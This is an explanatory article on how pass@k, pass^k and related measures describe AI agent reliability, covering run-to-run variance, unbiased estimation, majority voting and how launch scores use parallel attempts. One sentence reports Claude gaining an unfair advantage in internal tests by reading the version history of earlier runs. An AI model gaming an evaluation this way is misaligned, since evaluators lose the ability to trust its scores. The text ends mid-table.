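# What pass@k, pass^k and 50% time horizons say about the reliability of AI agents

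## Tasks, runs and what an average success rate leaves out

Pass@k, pass^k and the 50% time horizon measure how well AI agents perform on tests. All three have to account for the fact that an agent may succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on another. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Pass^k (said "pass hat k") is the chance that all k succeed. The 50% time horizon comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would work on it, at which an agent's predicted chance of success is one half. Most benchmark tables give the more familiar average success rate.

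An agent is a language model that takes actions, such as searching the web, querying a database or editing a file. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why agents vary, describes a loop in which the model writes out an action, and the software around it carries the action out and adds the result to the text the model works from. The model then writes its next action, and the loop repeats until the model stops. Differences in wording between attempts usually don't matter in a chatbot's answer, but they may lead an agent to refund a customer on one attempt and pass the case to a human on the next.

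### What a benchmark consists of

A benchmark is a collection of test problems, or tasks, each with a fixed starting state and a rule for success. The tasks in *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) involve customer service. In one, the agent works for an online shop and has a database of 500 users and 1,000 orders, functions for reading and changing that database, and a written policy. A second language model, following a script, plays a customer who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The policy allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, so the agent has to tell the customer how much each option would save, find out which one the customer prefers, and carry it out.

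A run is one complete attempt by an agent at one task. Papers also call it a trial, sample or rollout. Each run should begin from a clean copy of the starting state, so that earlier runs can't affect it. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* mentions internal tests in which its model Claude gained an unfair advantage on some tasks by reading the version history of earlier runs.

The grader is the procedure that decides whether a finished run succeeded. For the water bottle task, it is a program that compares the final database with the one outcome consistent with the policy and the customer's wishes, and checks the agent's messages for both sums of money. It doesn't check the steps the agent took, so, as Yao and colleagues concede, an agent could pass while breaking the policy, for instance by issuing the return before the customer had agreed to it.

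Graders can also reject correct work. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research results. An Anthropic researcher found several faults, including that the grader rejected "96.12" because it didn't match "96.124991…". After the faults were fixed and the model was run in a less restrictive harness, it scored 95%. Anthropic doesn't report how much of the gain came from each change. Success on a benchmark means meeting the grader's standard, which can be quite different from a user's.

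The harness in that example, which some papers call a scaffold, is the software around a model that gives it tools, manages its context (the text the model receives at each step) and may launch several runs. A model can't read or change a database or file without a harness, so every agent score belongs to the model and harness together. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) defines an agent as a pair of the two.

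### Why the same agent can pass once and fail once

The most direct cause of differences between runs of the same task is sampling. A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it scores every token in its vocabulary. The software divides the scores by a setting called the temperature, converts them into probabilities, and draws a token at random according to those probabilities.

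Hydari and Iqbal give a simplified example of a support agent choosing among four next moves, each treated as a single token. At temperature 1, the agent has about a 64% chance of looking up the order, 20% of escalating the case, 14% of asking the customer to clarify and 2% of denying the request, so more than a third of runs would start with something other than looking up the order. Halving the temperature raises the chance of looking up the order to 87%, doubling it lowers the chance to 45%, and the chance approaches 100% as the temperature approaches zero. Most providers set the temperature to 1 by default, according to *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026), so an agent in ordinary use normally samples its output.

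A model can give different responses to the same request even at temperature zero, which should in theory prevent this. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports sending one model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and getting 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. From the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

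The texts differed because a server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is. At different batch sizes, the chips add up the same numbers in a different order, and because they round as they go, the totals differ very slightly. When two tokens are nearly tied, that difference can change which one the model picks. When Thinking Machines rewrote the routines so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 texts came out identical. The new routines are slower, though. In a separate speed test, a job that took 26 seconds with the standard software took 42 with an improved version of them.

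A small difference in wording can change what an agent does, because each token becomes part of the text from which the model computes all later ones, and some tokens are commands. Bjarnason and colleagues ran Qwen3-32B twice at temperature zero on a task from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems in which a run succeeds if the repaired code passes a set of tests. The task called for a small addition to Django, a web framework. The two runs' reasoning was identical for the first 93 tokens. At the 94th, one continued "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other "Let me check the Django source code". The first run then searched a single file, put the new code in the wrong place and broke the program. The second searched the whole directory, read more of the code and solved the task.

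One pair of runs cannot prove that the phrase decided the result, because the two runs had many later chances to diverge or converge. It does show how a trivial difference in wording can affect the first command. Early splits are also normal. For DeepSWE-preview, another model in the study, the median pair of runs diverged at the 5th token at its usual temperature of 1, and at the 56th at temperature zero. Bjarnason and colleagues expect longer tasks to amplify such splits, but leave testing this to later work.

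Results can also vary between runs because of things outside the model. A web page may change from one day to the next, or a service may respond so slowly that the harness times out. Hydari and Iqbal point out that fixing the random seed for sampling doesn't prevent this variation.

The computing setup used to run an agent can also change its success rate. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) examines this on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of technical jobs such as building software from source. When the system shut down any run that went over its memory allowance even for a moment, infrastructure errors affected 5.8% of attempts. With no cap, the error rate fell to 0.5% and the success rate was 6 percentage points higher. Tripling the allowance removed most of the errors but barely changed the success rate, because most of the runs that had crashed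 were going to fail anyway. Most of the gain came above that level, where agents could use heavy methods that the tighter limits had ruled out, which in effect made the test easier. Anthropic staff have also noticed success rates changing with the time of day. They suspect slow responses at busy hours but have not measured the effect.

Some benchmarks simulate the user, which also makes results vary between runs. In τ-bench, the database and the customer's script stay the same on every run, but the model playing the customer samples its words, as the agent does, so the agent may face different phrasing each time. Results also depend on which model plays the customer. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), replacing one Claude model with another as the customer changed a GPT-4o agent's success rate by nearly 9 points. *UserProxyBench* (2026) tested a newer agent, GPT-5.5, whose average score ranged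 from 0.644 to 0.796 depending on the simulated user.

Real customers probably vary more than simulated ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 τ-bench tasks. The simulated users behaved more alike than the people did, gave more information at the start and objected less often when a conversation went wrong.

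If the grader is a language model, it can also grade the same run differently each time it is used, though this seems to have little effect on the overall score. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) had a model grade the same recorded runs three times, and the overall scores of the two agents had standard deviations of less than one percentage point.

### The per-task success rate and its average

It therefore makes sense to describe an agent's performance on a task by its per-task success rate, p, which is the probability that the agent succeeds in one run of that task. Anthropic gives the example of an agent with a success rate of 90% on one task and 50% on another. The rate depends on the whole setup, so the same model can have a different p on the same task if the memory limit, harness or simulated customer changes.

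An evaluator has to estimate the success probability p from repeated runs. Seven successes in ten runs, for example, give an estimate of 0.7. A single run establishes for certain only that p is above zero if the agent succeeds, or below one if it fails.

The headline score of a benchmark is the average of p over its tasks. If an agent's success rates on a benchmark's four tasks are 1, 0.9, 0.5 and 0, the average is (1 + 0.9 + 0.5 + 0) / 4 = 0.6, or 60%. This average is usually called pass@1 because it is also the share of tasks the agent would solve on average if it attempted each one once. Bjarnason and colleagues observe that most researchers run the agent once per task and report the fraction of runs that succeeded. That fraction is an estimate of pass@1, and it shifts somewhat if they repeat the runs.

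Two runs through the same few hundred tasks can have almost the same average success rate but different results on many of the individual tasks, because lucky successes and unlucky failures tend to cancel out. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026), a study of agents that operate websites, makes this point about repeated evaluations.

People may use a score to answer different questions. One is whether the agent can ever do a task, which is enough for a programmer with a reliable set of tests, who can throw away nine bad attempts and keep the tenth. Another is how often the agent succeeds, which is mostly what someone comparing two models on a broad mix of work will care about. A third is whether it succeeds every time. A shop that lets an agent handle refunds needs to know this, because each customer gets one attempt and isn't helped by the agent's success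 with others. The average success rate answers only the second question, and only for the benchmark as a whole, so it doesn't give p, the probability of success, for any single task.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism of average accuracy in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, because it cannot distinguish an agent that fails predictably on specific tasks from one that fails equally often but at random. For example, two hypothetical agents might attempt the same benchmark of 100 tasks.

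- Agent A always solves 50 of the tasks and never solves the other 50. Its p is 1 on half the benchmark and 0 on the rest.
- Agent B solves every task half the time. Its p is 0.5 on all 100.

A table of benchmark results can show the same 50% score for two agents that differ greatly in reliability. Agent A solves the same half of the tasks on every run and always fails the rest, so it scores exactly 50% each time. Agent B has a 50% chance of solving any given task, so its score varies a little from run to run and averages 50% over many runs.

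## Pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts

Agents A and B have the same average score, but they look very different once each gets eight attempts at every task. An agent that succeeds at a task with probability p fails with probability 1 − p, and it fails k independent attempts in a row with probability (1 − p)^k. Its chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

and pass@k is the average of this quantity over the benchmark's tasks. Agent B has a p of 0.5 on every task, so its chance of failing eight times in a row is 0.5^8, or 1 in 256, and its pass@8 is 99.6%. Agent A gains nothing from the extra attempts. It solves half the tasks on the first try and fails the other half eight times over, so its pass@8 is still 50%.

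An average success rate is therefore not enough to calculate pass@k. Putting 50% into the formula gives 99.6%, which is correct for Agent B but almost 50 points too high for Agent A. The correct method is to calculate pass@k for each task and then average the results.

### From pseudocode to Codex

The measure comes from research on code generation. Researchers used to score generated code by how closely its text matched a reference solution, which penalises correct programs that are written differently. In *SPoC*, Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues (2019) ran the code instead. Their system translated line-by-line descriptions into C++ programs. It had many candidate translations for each line, tried the most probable combinations first, and stopped when a program passed a set of public test cases. They reported the "success rate at B", the share of programs the system got right within B trials.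 This rate was about 25% when the system used only its top translation and 44.7% with 100 trials.

The trials in *SPoC* were steps in an ordered search, so they weren't independent attempts. The system also had to submit a single program at the end, which was then run on hidden tests. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) credits Kulal and colleagues with the measure and calls it pass@k, but its version is more lenient, because a problem counts as solved if any of k samples passes the tests and the model never has to choose one.

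Chen and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, introduced Codex, a language model trained further on public code. They tested it on HumanEval, a new set of 164 hand-written problems that each ask for a short Python function and have an average of 7.7 tests. The largest Codex model solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample per problem. With 100 samples per problem, it solved 70.2% according to the paper's abstract, or 72.3% according to its results table. These scores are for a 2021 model that wrote short functions in one go, without using tools or running its code.

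Three of the problems show where the gain came from. Codex had a 90% chance of solving the first in one sample, a 17% chance for the second and a 0.5% chance for the third. With ten samples, the chance of at least one correct program for the second problem rises to 84%. With 100 samples, the chance for the third rises to 39%.

The same results show that estimating pass@k from the average success rate can be far off. If Codex had had a 28.8% chance of solving each problem on any given attempt, its pass@10 would have been about 97%. It was actually 46.8%, because Codex solved some problems nearly every time and others almost never.

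### Estimating pass@k from a limited number of runs

Evaluators have to estimate pass@k from runs, just as they do p. The obvious method is to run the agent k times on each task and check whether any run succeeded. That yields a single yes or no per task, so the score can change a lot when someone repeats the experiment. Chen and colleagues made more runs than they needed, 200 per problem for values of k up to 100. For a task with n runs, of which c succeeded, their estimate is

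1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

The estimate is the chance that k of the n runs, picked at random without repeats, include at least one success. There are C(n, k) possible selections, and C(n − c, k) of them contain only failures, because n − c runs failed. The share with at least one success is therefore 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k). If fewer than k runs failed, every selection contains a success, so the estimate is 1.

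The estimate is unbiased, meaning it would be right on average if the evaluator repeated the experiment many times. Any selection of k runs is k independent attempts, so the probability that all of them fail is (1 − p)^k. The ratio in the formula is the fraction of such selections in which every run fails, so its expected value is also (1 − p)^k. Chen and colleagues prove the same result by summing over every possible value of c.

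Suppose an agent runs a task five times and succeeds on runs 2 and 4. There are ten ways to pick two of the five runs. Three of those pairs contain only failures: 1 and 3, 1 and 5, and 3 and 5. The estimate of pass@2 is therefore 1 − 3/10 = 0.7.

Estimating p as 2/5 and putting that into the original formula gives 1 − 0.6² = 0.64, which is too low on average because squaring 0.6 allows the same failed run to count as both attempts. Chen and colleagues found that the estimate remains too low even when n is more than five times k. Since the shortfall shrinks as n grows, a laboratory that used this method could make its model look better just by running it more often.

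Both methods assume that the runs are independent, which is another reason to begin each one from a clean copy of the starting state.

### How the score changes with k

Pass@k can't fall as k increases, because another attempt can't undo an earlier success. If an agent solves a task with probability p per attempt, the chance that its first k attempts fail and the next one succeeds is p(1 − p)^k. Going from k to k + 1 attempts raises the score by the average of this quantity over the tasks. A score therefore means little without its k, and two agents' scores are comparable only at the same k.

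Tasks with a high p raise pass@k mostly in the first few attempts, while tasks with a very low p can keep raising it for thousands. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Large Language Monkeys* with up to 10,000 samples per problem. They call pass@k "coverage", meaning the share of problems with at least one correct sample. On a set of competitive programming problems, the coverage of Gemma-2B, a small Google model, rose from 0.02% with one sample to 7.1% with 10,000. For many models, each tenfold increase in samples raised coverage by a roughly similar amount.

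The curve levels off at the share of tasks on which p is above zero. In principle that could be every task, because a model that gives every possible text some probability would eventually write the right one, but the probability can be too small to matter in practice. Brown and colleagues also tested eight Pythia models on the programming problems, and none solved any of the problems in 10,000 samples. They suspect that the models had seen too little code in training.

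A change that raises an agent's pass@1 can lower its pass@k at large k. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving each of ten tasks, and further training makes it certain to solve five and unable to solve the rest. Its pass@1 rises from 10% to 50%, while its pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 50%. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) discusses this problem in models trained by rewarding answers that an automatic checker accepts, and recommends reporting the whole pass@k curve from k = 1 to k = 256.

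Sampling temperature involves a similar trade-off. For a 679-million-parameter Codex model, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, because higher temperatures produce more varied samples, which are more likely to include a correct one. If a developer reports each score at its best temperature, the scores come from two different setups, and users may run the model at neither temperature.

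### Having a right answer and finding it

Pass@k doesn't identify which attempt succeeded. Chen and colleagues note that it amounts to letting an "oracle with prior knowledge of the unit tests" pick the best of k samples. In their tests, Codex-S, a version of Codex with extra training on correct functions, solved 37.7% of HumanEval problems with one sample. With 100 samples, at least one was correct for 77.5% of the problems, but the score was 44.5% when they submitted only the sample to which the model gave the highest average probability per token.

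In *Large Language Monkeys*, the gap between coverage and the accuracy of the chosen answers grew with the number of samples. Brown and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, 128 mathematics problems whose answers they could check against a key. Going from 100 samples to 10,000 raised coverage from 82.9% to 98.44%. They then tried to choose one answer per problem without the key, using the most common answer or a second model's ratings. Over the same range, the method that improved most went from 40.50% to 41.41%. On the hardest problems perhaps one sample in a hundred was right, so more sampling produced more correct answers, but they were hard to pick out from the even larger number of wrong ones.

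Some of that coverage could have been luck, since a model can reach the right number through bad reasoning. Brown and colleagues read 105 of the model's correct solutions to a set of easier problems and found the reasoning valid in more than 90% of them. The methods for choosing among samples still missed valid solutions.

Later work on software repair has narrowed the gap. *CodeMonkeys* (Ehrlich, Brown and colleagues, 2025), from the same research group, describes a system in which the model wrote ten candidate fixes and its own tests for each problem in SWE-bench Verified. In *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) used the same benchmark with eight candidates from GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model.

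| Study | k | One attempt | At least one of k correct | Submitted answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, Codex-S | 100 | 37.7% | 77.5% | 44.5% |
| Ehrlich and colleagues | 10 | 45.8% | 69.8% | 57.4% |
| Sunkaraneni and colleagues | 8 | 67.0% | 79.0% | 76.4% |

Choosing an answer captured about 17% of the possible gain in the first study, 48% in the second and 78% in the third. The studies used different models and numbers of candidates, and the Codex-S study also used a different benchmark, so these figures don't cleanly measure progress in choosing. Choosing was still difficult in *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), where doubling the samples from 8 to 16 raised pass@k on a hard set of geometry problems from 60.32% to 68.93%, but raised the accuracy of the chosen answer only from 37.87% to 37.99%.

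Sunkaraneni and colleagues prove with a simple example that more samples can't solve this by themselves. In their example, a task has ten possible answers, nine right and one wrong, and the agent picks at random with nothing to reveal which one is wrong. Eight attempts will almost certainly include a right answer, but someone who has to submit one of the eight still has a 90% chance of being right, the same as with a single attempt. To do better, they need other information, such as the result of a test. The next section covers how well voting and scoring models can supply that information, which matters a great deal for the scores in launch announcements.

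### When one success is enough

Pass@k is the right measure when the user can easily recognise a success and discard the failures, as a programmer with good tests often can. Brown and colleagues found that five attempts by a cheap model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, included a working fix for 29.6% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of the software benchmark. Single attempts by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 24.0% and 26.7%, and cost about four to five times as much as the five DeepSeek attempts combined. With 250 attempts per problem, DeepSeek produced a working fix for 56%.

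Those percentages depend on using the benchmark's own tests to identify the working fix. A programmer who reports a bug may not have a test for it yet, and then 56% is an upper limit on the success rate they could get.

More attempts also require more reliable tests, because each wrong attempt is another chance for the tests to accept a wrong solution. If the tests accept 2% of wrong solutions, an agent that makes 50 attempts at a problem it can't solve has a 64% chance of passing at least once. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite had tests that gave inconsistent results on the same code. In two cases, the correct fix had to put items in a fixed order, but some of the model's solutions left the order to chance and passed only when the order happened to be right.

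Formally checked proofs largely avoid this difficulty. In a language such as Lean, a proof is code, and a program called a proof checker accepts it only if every step follows from the rules. A mathematician can let a model fail thousands of times and keep the one proof the checker accepts. A person must still check that the formal statement matches what they meant to prove.

Pass@k is a poor measure for refunds and other irreversible actions, and even a harmless failure can waste hours when runs are long. In *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, Milletarì and Kundu (2026) summarize pass@k as "Can retries rescue the task?" and note that retries on long tasks may take too much time and computing power to be worthwhile.

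Pass@k also suits the assessment of misuse, where a high score indicates greater risk. An attacker can usually try again, needs only one success, and will generally know when an attempt has worked. In results from April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a computer network in 3 of 10 attempts. A 30% success rate would be poor for an employee's assistant, but the chance of at least one success in several attempts is closer to what a defender should worry about. For five attempts, the formula gives a pass@5 of 1 − 21/252, or about 92%, based on the same ten runs.

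The 92% figure depends on the attempts being independent and failure having no consequences. On a real network, a failed first attempt might alert the defenders and make the next one harder. Ten runs is also a small sample, which matters most when none of them succeeds. An agent with a 10% chance of completing an attack would fail ten times in a row about 35% of the time, so an evaluator who saw no successes couldn't conclude that an attacker who kept trying would also fail.

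### Counting unit tests as attempts

The formula for pass@k gives meaningless results if n counts something other than attempts. *Beyond Pass@k* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) analyses a version in which n was the number of unit tests run on a single submission and c was the number of tests it passed. An agent that made one attempt and passed 4 of 10 tests got a pass@5 of 1 − 6/252, or 0.976. Another that passed 2 of 5 tests got 1.000, because only three tests had failed and any selection of five had to include a pass.

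Both submissions had failed most of their tests, so neither had solved its task. The calculation gives the chance that at least one of five randomly chosen tests passed, which is close to 1 for almost any program that does something right. The tests also aren't independent attempts, because they all run the same code, and an error on its first line could make them all fail.

Jiang and colleagues compared the two calculations on simulated data in which three agents each attempted ten tasks eight times. When they counted tests, the agents scored between 0.96 and 0.98. When they counted runs, with success defined as passing at least 95% of the tests, one agent scored 0.125 and the other two scored zero.

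They describe the mistake as current practice in benchmarks for coding agents, but they demonstrate it only in their own benchmark, CodeBench, so it is unclear how common it is elsewhere. They call the corrected score "reliability@k", which is an unfortunate name because the score is ordinary pass@k. It counts a task as solved if at least one of k runs succeeds, so an agent that fails four times out of five can do very well on it.

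An agent can pass most of a task's tests without solving the task. In a small trial, Jiang and colleagues had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, make one attempt at each of five real software problems from SWE-bench Verified. Its submissions passed 80% of the hidden tests on average, but it solved only one problem. On one of the others, its submission passed all 644 tests of the software's existing behavior but failed both tests of the change the user had asked for.

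## Voting, selection and parallel compute in model launch scores

When AI companies turn many attempts into a single benchmark score, they have to choose among the attempts, as users without an answer key do. The several ways of choosing all need extra computing power while the model is answering, so companies often describe the results as "parallel compute" or "high compute" scores. In a launch table, such a score looks like an ordinary success rate, even if it took 64 or 1,000 attempts per question.

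### From many attempts to one answer

The simplest method is a majority vote. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a hard exam for high-school students in which every answer is a whole number. With voting, the harness sends the model each question 64 times, extracts the final number from each response and submits only the most common one for grading. The share of questions the system gets right is its consensus score, or cons@64.

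Voting only works if correct attempts give matching answers. Two correct repairs to the same program may have no line in common, so each would get a single vote. For tasks like this, developers use best-of-n selection. The model makes n attempts, a scorer rates them, and the harness submits the highest-rated one. According to Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025), the scorer can be a second copy of the model making the attempts or a scoring function trained for the purpose.

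For coding tasks, the harness can first discard attempts that fail the tests it can access. These are usually regression tests, which check that a program still does what it did before. If a model writes ten repairs and four break a regression test, the harness discards those four, the scoring model ranks the other six, and the top one goes to the grader. The grader's hidden tests also check the change the user asked for, but passing the regression tests doesn't show which of the six repairs makes that change. Claude Code's unsuccessful repair, which passed 644 tests, would not have been discarded at this step.

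Some products do all of this internally, so the user sends one request and sees one answer.

None of these methods can score higher than pass@k on the same attempts, because they can only pick a right answer if at least one attempt produced it. A perfect scoring model would reach pass@k, while one that rated attempts at random would do no better than pass@1.

### When more votes help

Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 40% of the time, its most common wrong answer 30% of the time, and many other answers the remaining 30% of the time. In ten attempts, the right answer gets about four votes and the most common wrong answer about three, so the wrong answer can easily get more votes by chance. In 1,000 attempts, the expected counts are 400 and 300, and the wrong answer is very unlikely to get more votes.

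The expected lead grows in proportion to the number of votes, but its standard deviation grows only with the square root. With 64 votes, the expected lead is 6.4 votes and the standard deviation is 6.6. With 1,000 votes, the expected lead is 100 and the standard deviation is 26. The right answer therefore wins about 83% of the time with 64 votes, 97% with 256 and more than 99.9% with 1,000.

If the shares are reversed, so that a wrong answer is more common than the right one, voting lowers accuracy. A single attempt is right 30% of the time, a vote among 64 attempts about 17%, and a vote among 256 about 3%.

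As the number of votes grows, a consensus score approaches the share of questions on which the right answer is the model's most common answer. That share can be far below pass@k, which requires only one right answer among the k attempts.

Voting also makes a system more consistent, including in its mistakes, because it pushes the success rate on each task towards 0 or 1. If a system that uses 256 votes gets a question wrong, it will probably give the same wrong answer if asked again, so getting the same answer twice is weak evidence that it's right.

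OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) gives scores for its o1 model with and without voting. On the 2024 AIME, 64 votes raised o1's score from 74.4% to 83.3%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, they raised it only from 77.3% to 78.0%, and its score on the biology questions fell from 69.2% to 68.4%. The fall in biology is small enough to be chance. One would expect such a small overall gain if o1 tended to repeat the same mistake on the science questions it got wrong, since voting can't correct that.

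### Launch scores in 2024 and 2025

OpenAI reported a third AIME score for o1, 93%, which it got by drawing 1,000 samples per question and ranking them with a learned scoring function. On a 15-question paper, o1 averaged 11.1 correct answers with one sample, 12.5 with a vote among 64 samples and 13.9 with the ranking. OpenAI opens the announcement by claiming that o1 places among the top 500 students in the United States on this exam, and explains further down that this claim is based on the 13.9 score, which took 1,000 samples per question.

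Users couldn't try that model on launch day either. OpenAI instead released o1-preview, an earlier version, in ChatGPT. It scored 44.6% on the same exam with one sample, less than half of the 93%, and 56.7% with 64 votes.

The same announcement shows how much selection can raise a programming score. OpenAI trained a version of o1 further for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, where the rules allowed 50 submissions per problem. The system wrote many candidate programs and chose 50 using the contest's public tests, tests written by the model and a learned scoring function. It scored 213 points, while choosing 50 at random would have scored 156 on average. When OpenAI allowed 10,000 submissions per problem, the model scored 362.14 without selection, above the gold medal threshold. That result is similar to pass@10,000, because the contest's grader identified the programs that worked.

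Three months later, OpenAI had ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI reasoning benchmarks, test an early version of its next model, o3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports a score of 75.7% on 100 private puzzles with six samples per puzzle, and 87.5% with 1,024. The total token counts imply about 56,000 tokens per sample in both cases, so the extra compute went into more samples rather than longer ones. ARC Prize doesn't explain how the system combined the samples into an answer.

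At the prices ARC Prize later applied, the cost per puzzle rose from about $26 to $4,560, compared with the roughly $5 per puzzle that ARC Prize had paid people. The time rose much less, from 1.3 to 13.8 minutes, presumably because many samples ran in parallel. The larger run solved about 12 more puzzles for an extra $453,000, or roughly $38,000 each.

OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the o3 it released in April 2025 was a different model. It scored 41% on the benchmark at its low compute setting and 53% at medium, according to the news site The Decoder. The model and the computing budget had both changed, so these scores don't show how much each contributed to the drop.

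#### The dispute over Grok 3

In February 2025, a chart of AIME scores led to a public argument between employees of xAI and OpenAI. xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) reported a score of 93.3% on the 2025 exam for its new model, Grok 3, and labelled it cons@64. *Did xAI lie about Grok 3's benchmarks* (2025) recounts that xAI's chart showed Grok 3 and the smaller Grok 3 mini beating o3-mini-high, OpenAI's best available model at the time. An OpenAI employee accused xAI of publishing misleading results, and others pointed out that the chart left out o3-mini-high's score at cons@64.

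The order was different on single attempts. Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* puts o3-mini-high at 86.6%, Grok 3 mini at 82% and Grok 3 at 77.3%. With 64 votes, Grok 3 mini rose to 90.8% and Grok 3 to 93.3%, both above o3-mini-high's single-attempt score.

Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, replied that his company was following OpenAI's practice. OpenAI's chart for o1 had indeed used solid bars for single attempts and shaded extensions for voting across 64 attempts. But OpenAI's charts had mainly compared its own models, as Tech Edition's *Did xAI mislead the public about Grok 3's benchmarks* notes. OpenAI's table for o1 also gave both AIME scores for every model.

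xAI didn't hide its method, since it labelled the consensus score and published the single-attempt scores too. The comparison was still unfair, because only one side had the benefit of voting. On single attempts OpenAI's model was ahead, though its lead over Grok 3 mini amounted to less than one question on a 15-question paper.

Someone later redrew the chart using consensus scores for every model, but the researcher Nathan Lambert pointed out that nobody knew what each score had cost to produce.

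xAI's text was less clear about GPQA, where it gave Grok 3 a score of 84.6% without mentioning votes in that sentence. *Budget for Reasoning to the Token* identifies this as a majority vote among 64 attempts. It lists the score beside 84.8% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came from a scoring model, and 79.7% for o3-mini at high effort.

#### Claude with and without parallel attempts

Anthropic launched Claude 3.7 Sonnet five days after xAI's post. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* (2025) reports that the model scored 63.7% on SWE-bench Verified with one attempt and 70.3% with several. For the higher score, Anthropic ran attempts in parallel, discarded those that broke visible regression tests and used a scoring model to choose among the rest. Anthropic doesn't say how many attempts it ran, so outsiders can't calculate the cost.

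Both scores cover 489 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, because the other 11 didn't work on Anthropic's systems. For its main single-attempt score, Anthropic counted those 11 as failures, which lowers it from 63.7% to about 62.3%. Comparing that score with 70.3% gives a gain of 8 points, but the parallel attempts added only 6.6.

Anthropic reported that its 84.8% score on GPQA used as much compute as 256 independent samples. It also said that parallel compute wasn't available in the model it was releasing.

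Anthropic's *Introducing Claude 4* uses much the same method for the next models, but on all 500 tasks. Parallel attempts and selection raised Claude Opus 4 from 72.5% to 79.4% and Claude Sonnet 4 from 72.7% to 80.2%, removing about a quarter of each model's failures. In Interconnects' *Claude 4 and Anthropic's bet on code*, Lambert calls the presentation arguably misleading because users had no access to the higher-scoring version. Another problem, which Anthropic disclosed in its notes, is that the OpenAI scores used for comparison covered only 477 of the tasks.

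#### Parallel attempts as a product

Grok 4 Heavy, which xAI launched in July 2025, was different because customers could buy it. Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on 'Humanity's Last Exam'* reports that Grok 4 scored 25.4% on a set of very hard academic questions without tools and 38.6% with them. Heavy, in which several agents work on the same problem, scored 44.4%. If Heavy had the same tools, the extra agents account for about 6 points of its 19-point lead over Grok 4 without tools. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Grok 4 Various Things*, regards the Heavy subscription as best-of-k sold as a product.

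Google's Gemini Deep Think, another product from 2025, also explores several lines of reasoning in parallel before it answers.

### Choosing the best effort setting

A company can also improve a score by choosing among settings. Recent models let the user set an effort level, which controls how much the model reasons before it acts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which introduced the company's new flagship model in September 2026, notes that each score in its results table is "the maximum at any effort", so different scores may come from different effort levels. Anthropic had earlier reported the better of Claude 4's scores with and without extended thinking, but it listed which mode it had used for each benchmark.

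Picking the highest of several scores favors lucky ones. Suppose a model performs equally well at six effort settings, and each measured score has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 point. The highest of the six will be about 1.3 points above the model's true average. A user who keeps one setting for everything will also miss any real gains from choosing the setting for each kind of task.

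OpenAI's note doesn't include the number of runs per task, so readers can't use it to judge how much a score would change if someone repeated the test. OpenAI says it ran its models in a research environment or through its programming interface (API), and that ChatGPT may give slightly different output.

Some results come with more detail. On SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without its source code, Astra's success rate was 88.0% with one attempt per task and 99.2% with up to four (pass@4). OpenAI put the single-attempt score in its table. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, OpenAI reports a score of 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task.

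### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same games

Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show that the harness can affect a score more than dozens of extra attempts. ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar two-dimensional games without instructions, so an agent has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. Its scores compare the number of actions the agent needed with the number people needed. They aren't success rates, so an agent can finish a game and still lose points.

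ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and the model selects which notes to carry forward as it plays. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's private reasoning from one step to the next and condenses the history when the conversation gets long. The costs below are for a whole test run, rounded to the nearest $100.

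| Effort setting | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost | Provider Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
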